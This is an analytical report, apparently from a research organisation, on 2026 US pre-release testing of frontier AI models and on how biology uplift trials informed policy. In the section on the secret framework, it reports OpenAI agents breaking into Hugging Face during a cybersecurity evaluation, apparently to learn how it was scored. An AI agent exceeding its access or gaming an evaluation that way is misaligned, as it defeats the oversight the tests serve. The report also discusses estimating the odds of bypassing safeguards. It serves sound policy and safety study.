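Trump's order is Executive Order 14409, and Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains the full text. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary procedure. In outline, the procedure has four parts:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
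- The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
- The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The tests cover only cyber capability. They exclude biological weapons, which Biden's 2023 order had covered, and include no uplift trials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order governing the tests does not define "covered frontier model" and provides no new funding.

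An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected it out of concern that the delay would stifle innovation. According to media reports it cites, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the limit was 30 days.

Even the shorter limit of 30 days could give testers much more time than the week or so that CAISI had with each of two recent Claude models. The 30 days also end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be before the public launch. For example, Anthropic let a few partners use Mythos Preview in April, two months before it released Fable 5. But the limit is a maximum, so a developer in a hurry can offer less time.

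### What testers can measure in 30 days

A month is long enough to run existing benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that CAISI finished its broad assessment of the Chinese model 22 days after the model's release. It covered capabilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking. The narrower joint test of Kimi K3 took a week, including publication.

Building a good benchmark takes much longer. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first product of a partnership with CAISI that the two announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts chose the questions, and people with doctorates reviewed them. Scale keeps the questions private and has run about 30 models on them. The models answered roughly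 half correctly on average, and the best scored about 67%.

No novices took part in DualChem, which Scale presents as a measure of uplift for novices. Its findings on safeguards are more useful. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

| Task | Time it took | Whether it fits into 30 days |
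|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber test (Kimi K3) | 7 days | Yes |
| Broad set of benchmarks (GLM-5.2) | 22 days | Yes, if the tests are ready |
| Fixing and retesting one safeguard (Fable 5) | At most 18 days | Only if testers find the fault early |
| Laboratory trial with novices (Active Site) | 8 weeks of sessions alone | No |
| New expert-written benchmark (DualChem) | Up to 20 months | No |

A small uplift trial for hacking might fit too. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into the simulated company network that UK AISI and CAISI used for Kimi K3. If an agency had already recruited and vetted participants, it could assign some to work with the new model and some without it, and have results within weeks. The trial could probably detect only a large effect, but it would measure how much the model helps people hack, which no automated benchmark does.

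It is much harder to show in a month that nobody will get past a model's safeguards. Suppose that finding a particular bypass takes 5,000 hours of searching on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The probability of finding it within *h* hours is then:

*P* = 1 − e^(−*h* ÷ 5,000)

In an invented example, ten government testers working a total of 1,680 hours over 21 working days would have about a 29% chance of finding a particular flaw in a model's safeguards. After launch, 10,000 users who each spent one hour trying would have an 86% chance. This difference helps explain what happened to Fable 5. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards in the month before launch, but Amazon's report still reached the government within three days of the launch.

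Testers who find no bypass in 30 days have therefore learned little about whether one exists. They can learn much more by testing the model with its safeguards switched off. A developer's ability to repair safeguards quickly after release may matter more than finding no bypass beforehand. Anthropic has promised a team to monitor reports of bypasses around the clock and a programme through which security researchers can submit them.

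Repairs also use up testing time. If a new safeguard takes 18 days to train and check, as one did for Fable 5, testers must find the fault by about day 12 for the repair to be ready by day 30.

### When tester and developer disagree

The order bars the use of its testing provisions to require a licence or approval for new models, so a developer may release its model after the 30 days even if it rejects the testers' conclusion or is still waiting for one. The Brennan Center doubts that a month is enough to agree on how serious a weakness is and how to repair it. The order contains no procedure for resolving such a dispute.

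But it also leaves agencies' other legal powers untouched, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The department used that power against Fable 5 before the agencies had finished designing the new procedure. So a developer is free to ignore the government's testers before a launch, but risks losing its foreign customers afterwards. If it can't separate foreign customers from American ones, it may lose all its customers.

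Companies have good reason to comply even when the testers are wrong. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Hale (2026) reported that month, in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, that the White House was also pressing Meta to sign up for the voluntary reviews.

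The Brennan Center says that some AI companies have donated to Trump or to projects connected with him and can plead their case to him directly. If so, a well-connected developer might persuade the administration to disregard a sound test result, while a developer on bad terms with it might be penalized on the basis of a weak one. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon when the Commerce Department acted. Allies of the administration deny that this influenced the decision.

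The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the NSA's director both setting the threshold for a covered frontier model and deciding which models reach it, because no one outside the government can then catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts and don't depend on AI companies for money. Although the procedure is already short of time, this extra step would use none of the 30 days if a centre examined the benchmarks and the threshold before any model arrived.

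A rule for inconclusive results, like the one Anthropic had in 2025, would also help. The government could decide in advance whether a developer should wait, add safeguards or proceed when a test is unfinished or disputed. It may already have done so, but the public has no way of knowing.

### The halt to public reports

On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue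 its tests and share the results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Security is a good reason to delay publishing some results. If testers find a flaw in an American model's safeguards, publishing it before the developer fixes it could help attackers. But the agency can publish after the fix, just as security researchers often wait for a repair before they disclose a software bug.

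Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI resume publishing its research "to the extent possible". His letter, which his office reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), supported the NSA's part in the new tests. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

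CAISI resumed publishing on 17 July with an assessment of GLM-5.2, about five weeks after the Journal's report. There is no public evidence that Budd's letter was the reason. NIST has since listed assessments of Kimi K3 and of GLM-5.3, which came out in August, as well as guidance on handling incidents. In the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI says that both models' safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks, so the administration evidently doesn't consider all such findings too sensitive to publish.

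The new assessments are all of Chinese models. The latest assessments in NIST's list devoted to American models are the two joint tests with UK AISI from late 2024, so the June halt did little to reduce what the public was learning about American models. But it made CAISI less likely to publish its own account of Fable 5, the only case where its results could have been checked against both the company's claims and the administration's.

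CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations, which leaves the classified ones to other agencies. An Associated Press story from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says that officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the connection might bring the centre more money and influence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. The story also says that the centre has stopped publishing its research, which is too sweeping given the reports on Chinese models.

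### A testing framework that few have read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It then decided not to publish the framework and to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials presented the final version at a meeting in early August and did not let anyone keep a copy, scan it or photograph it, so the companies have largely had to rely on memory.

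The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News asked about it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them. It received 132 pages, which reveal very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. The threshold may need to be secret for the same reason. There seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret, including who sees the results, how long each stage takes and what happens when the two sides disagree. Attackers would gain little from these details, and companies need them to decide whether to take part.

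Secrecy about the procedure also gives an advantage to the companies that were briefed on it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that firms without a briefing would face a complicated choice whether to opt in. Critics in Nolan's (2026) *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticised the secrecy, so the objection doesn't come only from people who want stricter rules.

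Axios' sources say that the framework also lacks a process for companies to publicly report incidents that their models cause before release. One such incident occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. An inquiry like this can establish within weeks what happened in a single case, but not how often such incidents happen. Two members of Congress had already introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" on 23 July, based on OpenAI's own disclosure, Last Week in AI reported.

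## How quickly results go out of date

Government testers can finish a set of benchmarks within a month, but a trial with human participants takes much longer, and new models come out in the meantime. Turnaround time (from the start of a study to its publication) and model lag (from the tested models' release to the study's publication) therefore often run to many months.

Turnaround runs from the first known work with participants or, for the benchmark test in the last row, from the model's release. Where a study used several models, the lag column shows which one the lag is counted from. A dash means no figure is public.

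| Study | Models tested | Start | Published | Turnaround | Model lag | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | Two unnamed models | About summer 2023 | 25 January 2024 | Roughly 4 to 8 months | At least 4 months | — |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, version of June 2023 | — | 31 January 2024 | — | 7.5 months | — |
| Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | — | May 2025 | — | None | — |
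| Romero-Severson and colleagues (Los Alamos) | o1 | July 2024 | 15 December 2025 | About 17 months | 12 months | — |
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others | 26 June 2025 | 18 February 2026 | Nearly 8 months | 9 months (Claude Opus 4) | $1.9 million |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* (Scale AI and SecureBio) | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others | About April 2025 | 26 February 2026 | About 10 months | 10 months (o3) | — |
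| UK AISI and CAISI's cyber test | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | 7 days | — |

Anthropic had no lag because it tested its own model before release and published the result with the model. Outside researchers usually can't do that. The Los Alamos pilot had the longest lag, although only ten people took part. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that the laboratory had been assessing GPT-4o's help with experiments since July 2024. The Los Alamos researchers switched to o1 for the final version, and OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5 by the time they published their paper.

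Active Site's figure leaves out the months of preparation before the first session. Laboratory sessions took only eight weeks of the time it includes, so faster analysis would save more time than a shorter trial.

### How a correct finding expires

RAND's January 2024 result was about two language models from 2023. Later models can't make it false, but it soon became a poor guide to the models people were using. In April 2025, less than 15 months after the RAND and OpenAI studies, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures troubleshooting. The test scores one answer per question, which, as *LLM Novice Uplift* points out, can understate or overstate how useful a model is to someone who can talk to it for hours. Even so, o3 was a very different tool from the models RAND's teams had.

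A result can be worded so that readers can't tell how old it is. In their key findings, Mouton and colleagues write that attack planning is "currently" beyond the models' abilities, but they give the date, summer 2023, only later. Someone who read the key findings in 2025 could easily have applied them to that year's models. Hong and colleagues made this mistake harder to make by putting "Mid-2025" in their title.

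On 31 December 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which seems to contradict the 2024 report. Brent and McKelvey (2025) had posted a first version on 12 June. They questioned three models from 2024 about a demanding virology procedure and judged the models' instructions accurate. They also argued that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people are supposed to learn only by doing. One of their examples was a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive.

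The two RAND publications are compatible, partly because the models had changed. Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far 2023 models were from being useful to attackers, and that the risk could change as models improved, so a large improvement within a year would not contradict them.

They would be compatible even if they had tested the same models. A model can give accurate instructions that an attacker could also have found with a search engine, and Brent and McKelvey had no internet-only group to rule this out. Their argument about tacit knowledge has the same problem. If written instructions are enough to teach dangerous laboratory work, textbooks and published papers may be enough too. This is a reason to worry more about biological attacks in general, but it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from AI.

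Brent and McKelvey's evidence was also ageing. The newest model they tested, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, was 14 months old when RAND published their paper, whose title included the word "contemporary". Seven weeks later, Hong and colleagues published a null result for newer models. In August 2026, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* quoted Steph Guerra, the lead author of another RAND report, as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which could make someone who read only the headlines think that RAND had changed its mind twice.

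Some results of a study stay useful longer than others. The 6.6% success rate of Active Site's control group doesn't depend on any AI model, so researchers can use it to plan later trials. The results for assembling DNA will probably go out of date sooner, because models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts. Hong and colleagues noted that newer systems built for biology also make significantly fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences.

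### What the experts expected

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, suggests that officials can't rely on scheduling studies and safeguards in advance, because researchers can't reliably predict when a dangerous capability will arrive. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, and how their answer would change if AI reached various capabilities by early 2026.

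The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio tested o3 and found that it had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The experts' real estimate was not necessarily 1.5% after o3's result, because people don't always revise their views as they said they would. When the condition is met, they may decide that the test was a worse measure of danger than they had thought. The institute's later survey about Active Site's trial gives some evidence of this. It took place months after o3's result, yet Parry and colleagues report that participants' median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.3% before they learned the trial's results. This survey covered a broader range of outbreaks, which should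 have raised the estimate, but it also had different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The two surveys show errors in opposite directions. In the first, most participants expected models to match the best virologists on a written test at least five years later than they did. In the second, most overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. Correcting for the first error by assuming that everything will happen sooner would have made the second worse.

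### A trial every six months

Luca Righetti, a METR researcher and a senior author of the Active Site paper, wrote METR's proposal for in-depth trials about twice a year. The trials would check what companies' benchmark scores mean in practice.

Suppose one trial finds that models scoring 40% on a benchmark raise novices' laboratory success rate by two percentage points, and the next finds that models scoring 60% raise it by eight. A company whose new model scores 70% could then estimate within days that the model would raise the rate by about 11 points.

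With trials of the present size, such an estimate would be very rough. The confidence interval for Active Site's result is about 17 points wide, so two such trials could hardly show whether higher scores go with larger gains. The relationship can also change between trials, as people get better at using AI or as developers build tools around a model. Once every new model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, researchers can't use it to compare them, so they would have to keep replacing the benchmarks and linking the new ones to trial results.

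Six months between trials also doesn't mean that evidence is at most six months late. Suppose a trial starts every six months and takes eight months from its first session to publication, as Active Site's did. A model released just before a trial starts gets its result after eight months. A model that just misses the start has to wait six months for the next trial and then another eight for the result:

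average wait = 8 + (6 ÷ 2) = 11 months

Running trials every three months would shorten the average wait to 9.5 months. Cutting the time to publication from eight months to four would shorten it to seven months without more trials. Righetti thinks teams can work faster now that they have learned how to run these studies.

Two trials a year at Active Site's price would cost $3.8 million, which is small next to what AI companies spend, and repeats might cost less. Staff are scarcer than money. If each trial still takes four people more than a year, running one every six months would require at least two or three such teams working at once.

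Repeated trials can also create some of the risk they measure. OpenAI kept its 2024 study to 100 participants partly because every repeat exposes new people to information about biological threats. If five companies each ran a study of that size twice a year, 1,000 people would take part annually. OpenAI reduced the danger partly by checking participants' backgrounds. Active Site used harmless materials, but its participants still practised skills that can be misused.

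### Updating a trial while it runs

Righetti also suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when officials need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting, and new participants would use whichever models had just come out. This would shorten the wait for a first result, but fewer participants would use each model.

If researchers recruit 150 people every six months and a new leading model appears every two months, each model gets about 25 people with AI and 25 without. If 6.6% of the control group succeed, the smallest gain the trial has an 80% chance of detecting is about 30 percentage points, roughly twice the figure for a trial of Active Site's size. Comparing each model's 25 users with all 75 control participants from the six months would lower the 30 points only to about 28, because the AI group is still small.

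Pooling the control participants also assumes that people without AI do equally well throughout the trial, which becomes less certain as AI spreads into ordinary software. Even in Active Site's eight-week trial, 4 of the 76 control participants said they had occasionally used AI tools to help with the study. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions, but researchers running a trial with no end date would have to keep such use low for years.

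Another remedy is to give new models to people who are already taking part. Active Site did this with two models that came out in the last weeks of its trial. The comparison between the groups stays fair because the trial still assigned access to AI at random. But the result reflects a changing mix of models, and a model that arrives late can do little to help someone whose experiment has already failed.

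Participants may also ignore the new model. In *LLM Novice Uplift*, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. The researchers found no significant effect on their results, as would be expected with so few users. Listing the newest model can therefore make a study look more current than it is. Researchers should report how much each model was used, as Active Site did, and could require some participants to use only the new one.

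### When the next trial is too late

Righetti's scheme tolerates a few months of higher risk because companies can correct their mistakes. He says it fails when nobody can withdraw a release, when the stakes between trials are too high, or when the next trial is too far away.

The experts' forecasts give a sense of how high the stakes could be. If a model without adequate safeguards raised the annual risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and nobody strengthened them during an 11-month wait for a trial, the expected number of additional deaths would be at least:

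0.012 × (11 ÷ 12) × 100,000 = 1,100

This probably overstates the harm from waiting for a result on one model, because the experts' estimate was for a world where AI in general had become that capable. But it shows that a small probability doesn't by itself make a delay acceptable.

Righetti therefore wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4. Companies would still have to decide in advance which results require them to turn the safeguards on. They would also be paying for safeguards that might prove unnecessary, and if they turned them on early, some biologists would be refused answers they need.

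Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The scenario also required leading models to stay closed, so we can infer little from the lower estimate about open-weight models.

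A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first sell access to the model, with safeguards, and publish the weights only after a trial of that model. On the schedule above, this would delay publication by 8 to 14 months. A competitor might publish an equally capable open model during that time, and the delay would then have protected people only until that release.

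## What policymakers did with the biology studies

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department had to advise the President on whether to restrict open-weight models. The RAND and OpenAI studies were six months old by then, and neither had tested novices using a model without safeguards.

A study can change a decision, give officials a citation for a decision they already favoured, become the subject of a dispute, or have no visible effect. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because officials can cite a study in the same words whether or not it changed their minds.

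### Monitoring instead of restriction

NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the advice, discussed weapons in a chapter titled *Public Safety*. It cited RAND's final report in five of the chapter's notes but did not cite OpenAI's study.

| Claim in the chapter | Source NTIA gives | What RAND tested |
|---|---|---|
| Modified open models are hard to monitor | RAND and a public comment | No modified models |
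| Language models can supply existing dual-use information | RAND | Models that did supply some |
| It is unclear how much open models add to closed models and search engines | RAND | Models against the internet, but not open models against closed ones |
| No current model offers uplift over the internet | None | Two models, with 12 teams in the main comparison |
| Earlier tests may not cover every relevant model | RAND | Two unnamed models |
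| Making a weapon also takes expertise and equipment | RAND | Written plans only |

The third and fourth claims conflict, because NTIA can't know that open models add nothing to a search engine if it is unclear what they add. The denial of uplift also goes further than RAND's full report, in which RAND said its results could not disprove the risk. NTIA's only note to that denial cites a counterexample, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Neither RAND nor OpenAI had tested tools of that kind.

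NTIA recommended monitoring for reasons that would have stood even if RAND's teams had done much better with a chatbot. It argued that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether open weights did more harm than good, and that a ban would cut off the research needed to find out. It added that a US restriction would achieve little if other countries kept releasing models, and noted that some commenters thought the First Amendment protected the publication of weights.

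The studies are therefore best described as support for a decision that had several other grounds. They probably still mattered, because NTIA wrote that restrictions on access should require significant evidence of risk, and two large positive results would have made it much harder to call the evidence insufficient. Since that standard puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, a null result from a small trial leaves the weights open. Anthropic's 2025 rule put the burden on the other side, so an inconclusive trial left the safeguards on.

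### The sceptical review

Five months after NTIA's report, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the published evidence did not justify the attention governments were giving to AI and biological weapons. In their reading, language models of the time did not make anyone meaningfully more able to plan and carry out an attack than the internet alone did.

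In their review, Peppin and colleagues rely on four chatbot studies: the MIT classroom exercise, the RAND and OpenAI studies, and a test of Claude 3 in which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving the number of participants. They summarize the last three as showing a non-significant increase in risk. This isn't quite right, because RAND's teams did slightly worse with a model, and the review's own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The larger problem is that they infer "no meaningful increase" from "no significant difference", which trials this small can't support.

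Peppin and colleagues make a stronger case for studying the whole path from an idea to an attack. In December 2024 they knew of no experiment that connected better access to information with success at any later stage. Active Site's laboratory trial partly filled that gap 14 months later. Peppin and colleagues also argue that even if a chatbot helps with planning, an attack may remain unlikely because the other steps are so hard.

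This is true of the absolute risk but not of the relative one. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials, a 10% chance of producing the agent and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

If a model raises the first figure to 75% and changes nothing else, the chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. The attack is still very unlikely but 50% more likely than before, and whether that is acceptable depends on how many people it would kill.

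Peppin and colleagues also quote the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress and had reached the same view. In January 2024 it stated that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon, because they provide no information beyond what is on the internet. RAND and OpenAI published their studies that month, so the date doesn't show whether the commission relied on either. The commission's reason also differs from the studies' reasons, since a chatbot that provides no new information could still help people use what is already public.

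Peppin and colleagues open their review's conclusion with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on those who see a danger. But they also call it irresponsible to dismiss the risk, which they describe as a future one, and recommend more attention to models built for biology. They oppose requiring companies to run tests that lack a sound method.

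### Waiting as a choice

The usual answer to the sceptics is that waiting for proof is also a decision. Developers keep releasing models while the government waits, and NTIA itself warned that proof of danger might come only after a release. A rule of "no restriction without proof" therefore allows releases by default when the evidence is weakest.

The sceptics can reply that early rules are also hard to undo. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give weight to both sides of this "evidence dilemma", as do Bengio and colleagues.

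Senate Bill 1047, a contested California bill from 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harms", including those from mass-casualty weapons. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could readily get elsewhere. In effect, it would have written into law the comparison with the internet on which RAND and OpenAI had based their studies.

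Both sides appealed to evidence, but they were talking about different periods. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, partly because they thought it wasn't based on sound evidence. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged him to sign it, writing that the most powerful models might soon widen access to biological weapons. The 2024 null results fit the first position but provide almost no evidence about the second, which concerned future models that couldn't yet be tested.

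Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he called for rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and where they are heading. He mentioned no uplift study, so the biology studies had no visible part in the decision. His main complaint was that the bill picked out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was, and a better biology trial would not have resolved that.

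California's Senate Bill 53, passed a year later, aims to address the lack of evidence. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies gain powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Requiring disclosure is sensible under uncertainty because it does little damage if the danger turns out to be small. But it gives less protection than a restriction if the danger is large, and it depends on companies running informative tests.

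### Reports that could not use the trials

Biden's 2023 order told the Department of Defense to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025, about two months after Trump rescinded the order. It deals mainly with AI tools trained on biological data, not chatbots. The report concluded that these tools could help design fairly simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch, and that physical production remained a bottleneck. It recommended that agencies monitor the tools and their training data, and decide in advance how they would respond if the tools gained certain abilities.

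The uplift trials could contribute little to the National Academies committee's work. RAND and OpenAI had measured whether chatbots help people find and organise known information, while the committee was mostly asking whether specialised design tools could produce something previously unknown. Officials therefore can't use the National Academies report to show that chatbots are harmless, or the RAND study to show that design tools are.

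Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on 3 February 2026, 15 days before Active Site released the largest laboratory trial. To assess the danger from novices, the report cited the companies' own tests, which had failed to rule it out. Anyone who relied on the report for the current evidence that spring would have missed the best trial on the question.

The documented effects of Active Site's trial are on opinions. Some forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk, and METR knows of several people who did the same. Trump's June order, the main federal testing policy of 2026, covers only cyber capability, so the agencies that carried it out had no reason to use a biology trial. AI models were finding serious software flaws that year, which is enough to explain the order's focus, so the omission of biology is not evidence that the trial's null result persuaded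 the White House.

### Who paid and who advised

RAND had to defend its independence before it had any results. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April for research on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both gifts, and also sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Critics told Politico that the network was focusing Congress on speculative catastrophes and steering it toward licensing rules that would protect the biggest AI companies.

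RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that "strict guidelines" keep any funder from influencing its analysis or outcomes, and that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy denied that money motivated it or the groups it funds, and argued that the rules would burden the largest companies most.

Accounts of the total differ because they count different gifts. Politico added the two spring gifts and got just over $15 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October 2023, which Senator Ted Cruz later added to the $5.5 million spring gift to get $16 million for AI. If these are three separate gifts, as their dates and purposes suggest, they total $26 million.

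It is unclear whether any of Open Philanthropy's money paid for the exercise with mock attackers. RAND said it funded the exercise from gifts and its own income, and Politico's article does not say who paid. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny used the $5.5 million for a training programme and for a fund to produce information that policymakers need, a description broad enough to include the exercise.

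RAND's finding that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack gives some reason to doubt that a funder steered the study, since a donor who wanted Washington alarmed would not have welcomed it. But a null result suits AI companies, and Matheny also had a tie to one of them, so the finding can't rule out both kinds of influence. The same caution applies to the sceptics, since four of the 13 contributors to the 2024 review worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. Walsh expected people to perceive a conflict of interest in any study a company paid for itself.

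On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST with concerns about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety without an open competition. They wrote that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right." Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited two unnamed sources who identified RAND as one of the intended partners. It also reported that a footnote in the letter listed a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of work without academic peer review. The date and subject fit RAND's October report, which had no comparison with the internet.

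That was a fair criticism of the October report, and RAND's final report six weeks later partly addressed it by adding one. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process but had not made any decisions. The letter is the clearest case of officials disputing one of these studies, though the public can't tell whether RAND lost a grant because of it.

A separate argument concerned RAND's role in Biden's executive order. In a letter on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, demanded that RAND explain that role. He relied on another Politico story, which reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section on AI safety. RAND's spokesperson had described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s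 Executive Order* (2023) quotes Hiday as saying that RAND exists to do research and then share it.

Cruz's letter is a partisan document that also accuses the administration of planning to censor Americans. Its best evidence is that the order contained all six policies a RAND official had recommended to Congress weeks earlier. That overlap is consistent with RAND having written the section, but also with RAND and the White House both having picked up ideas already common among specialists. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* makes the similar point that two officials' ties to another think tank don't prove that it dictated their opinions.

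RAND's advisers had some influence on the order, but RAND's comparison of teams with and without chatbots can't have shaped it, because Biden signed the order 12 weeks before RAND published the results. The same section of the order commissioned the NTIA report that later cited RAND five times. That isn't improper, but it means the order and the report are not two independent signs of how seriously the government took the evidence.

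### What would show that a study mattered

To say that a study caused a decision is to say that officials would have decided differently without it. Suppose NTIA had an 80% chance of recommending monitoring if RAND had never run its exercise, and a 90% chance given the null result. If the study could only push toward monitoring, the probability that it made the difference is:

(0.90 − 0.80) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 11%

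If the chance without the study had been only 30%, the same calculation would give 67%. NTIA's report would contain the same notes in either case, so counting citations can't tell the two cases apart.

Other records could:

- drafts from before and after the study arrived, with a changed recommendation;
- memos or minutes in which officials gave the result as their reason;
- a similar decision by officials who had not seen the study;
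- a rule, written before the result, that tied each possible outcome to an action.

NTIA's drafts would probably not show whether the studies influenced it. It asked for public comments in late February 2024, after both studies had come out, so it may have known about them before it wrote any draft. Memos are better evidence, but people sometimes write them to justify what they have already chosen. Officials could instead write down what they intend to do, and how likely they think a danger is, before a study's results come out, as the forecasters did for Active Site's trial.

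A rule is most convincing when it is written in advance, because nobody can adjust it to suit the result. Anthropic's limits for Claude Opus 4 came close to being such a rule. NTIA sketched another in an appendix table, as an illustration rather than a policy. It depends on how much training someone would need to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. Under this rule, if the materials are heavily regulated but an average person could do the rest, the agency should consider restricting models. If the work would still take a master's degree or a doctorate, the agency should do nothing.

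NTIA's table would still need a success rate, a comparison group and a margin of error to establish who "is enabled by AI". In Active Site's trial, about 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without it. Following the table as written, one official could conclude that AI enables some ordinary people to do the work, and another that it enables nobody, because just as many managed without it.
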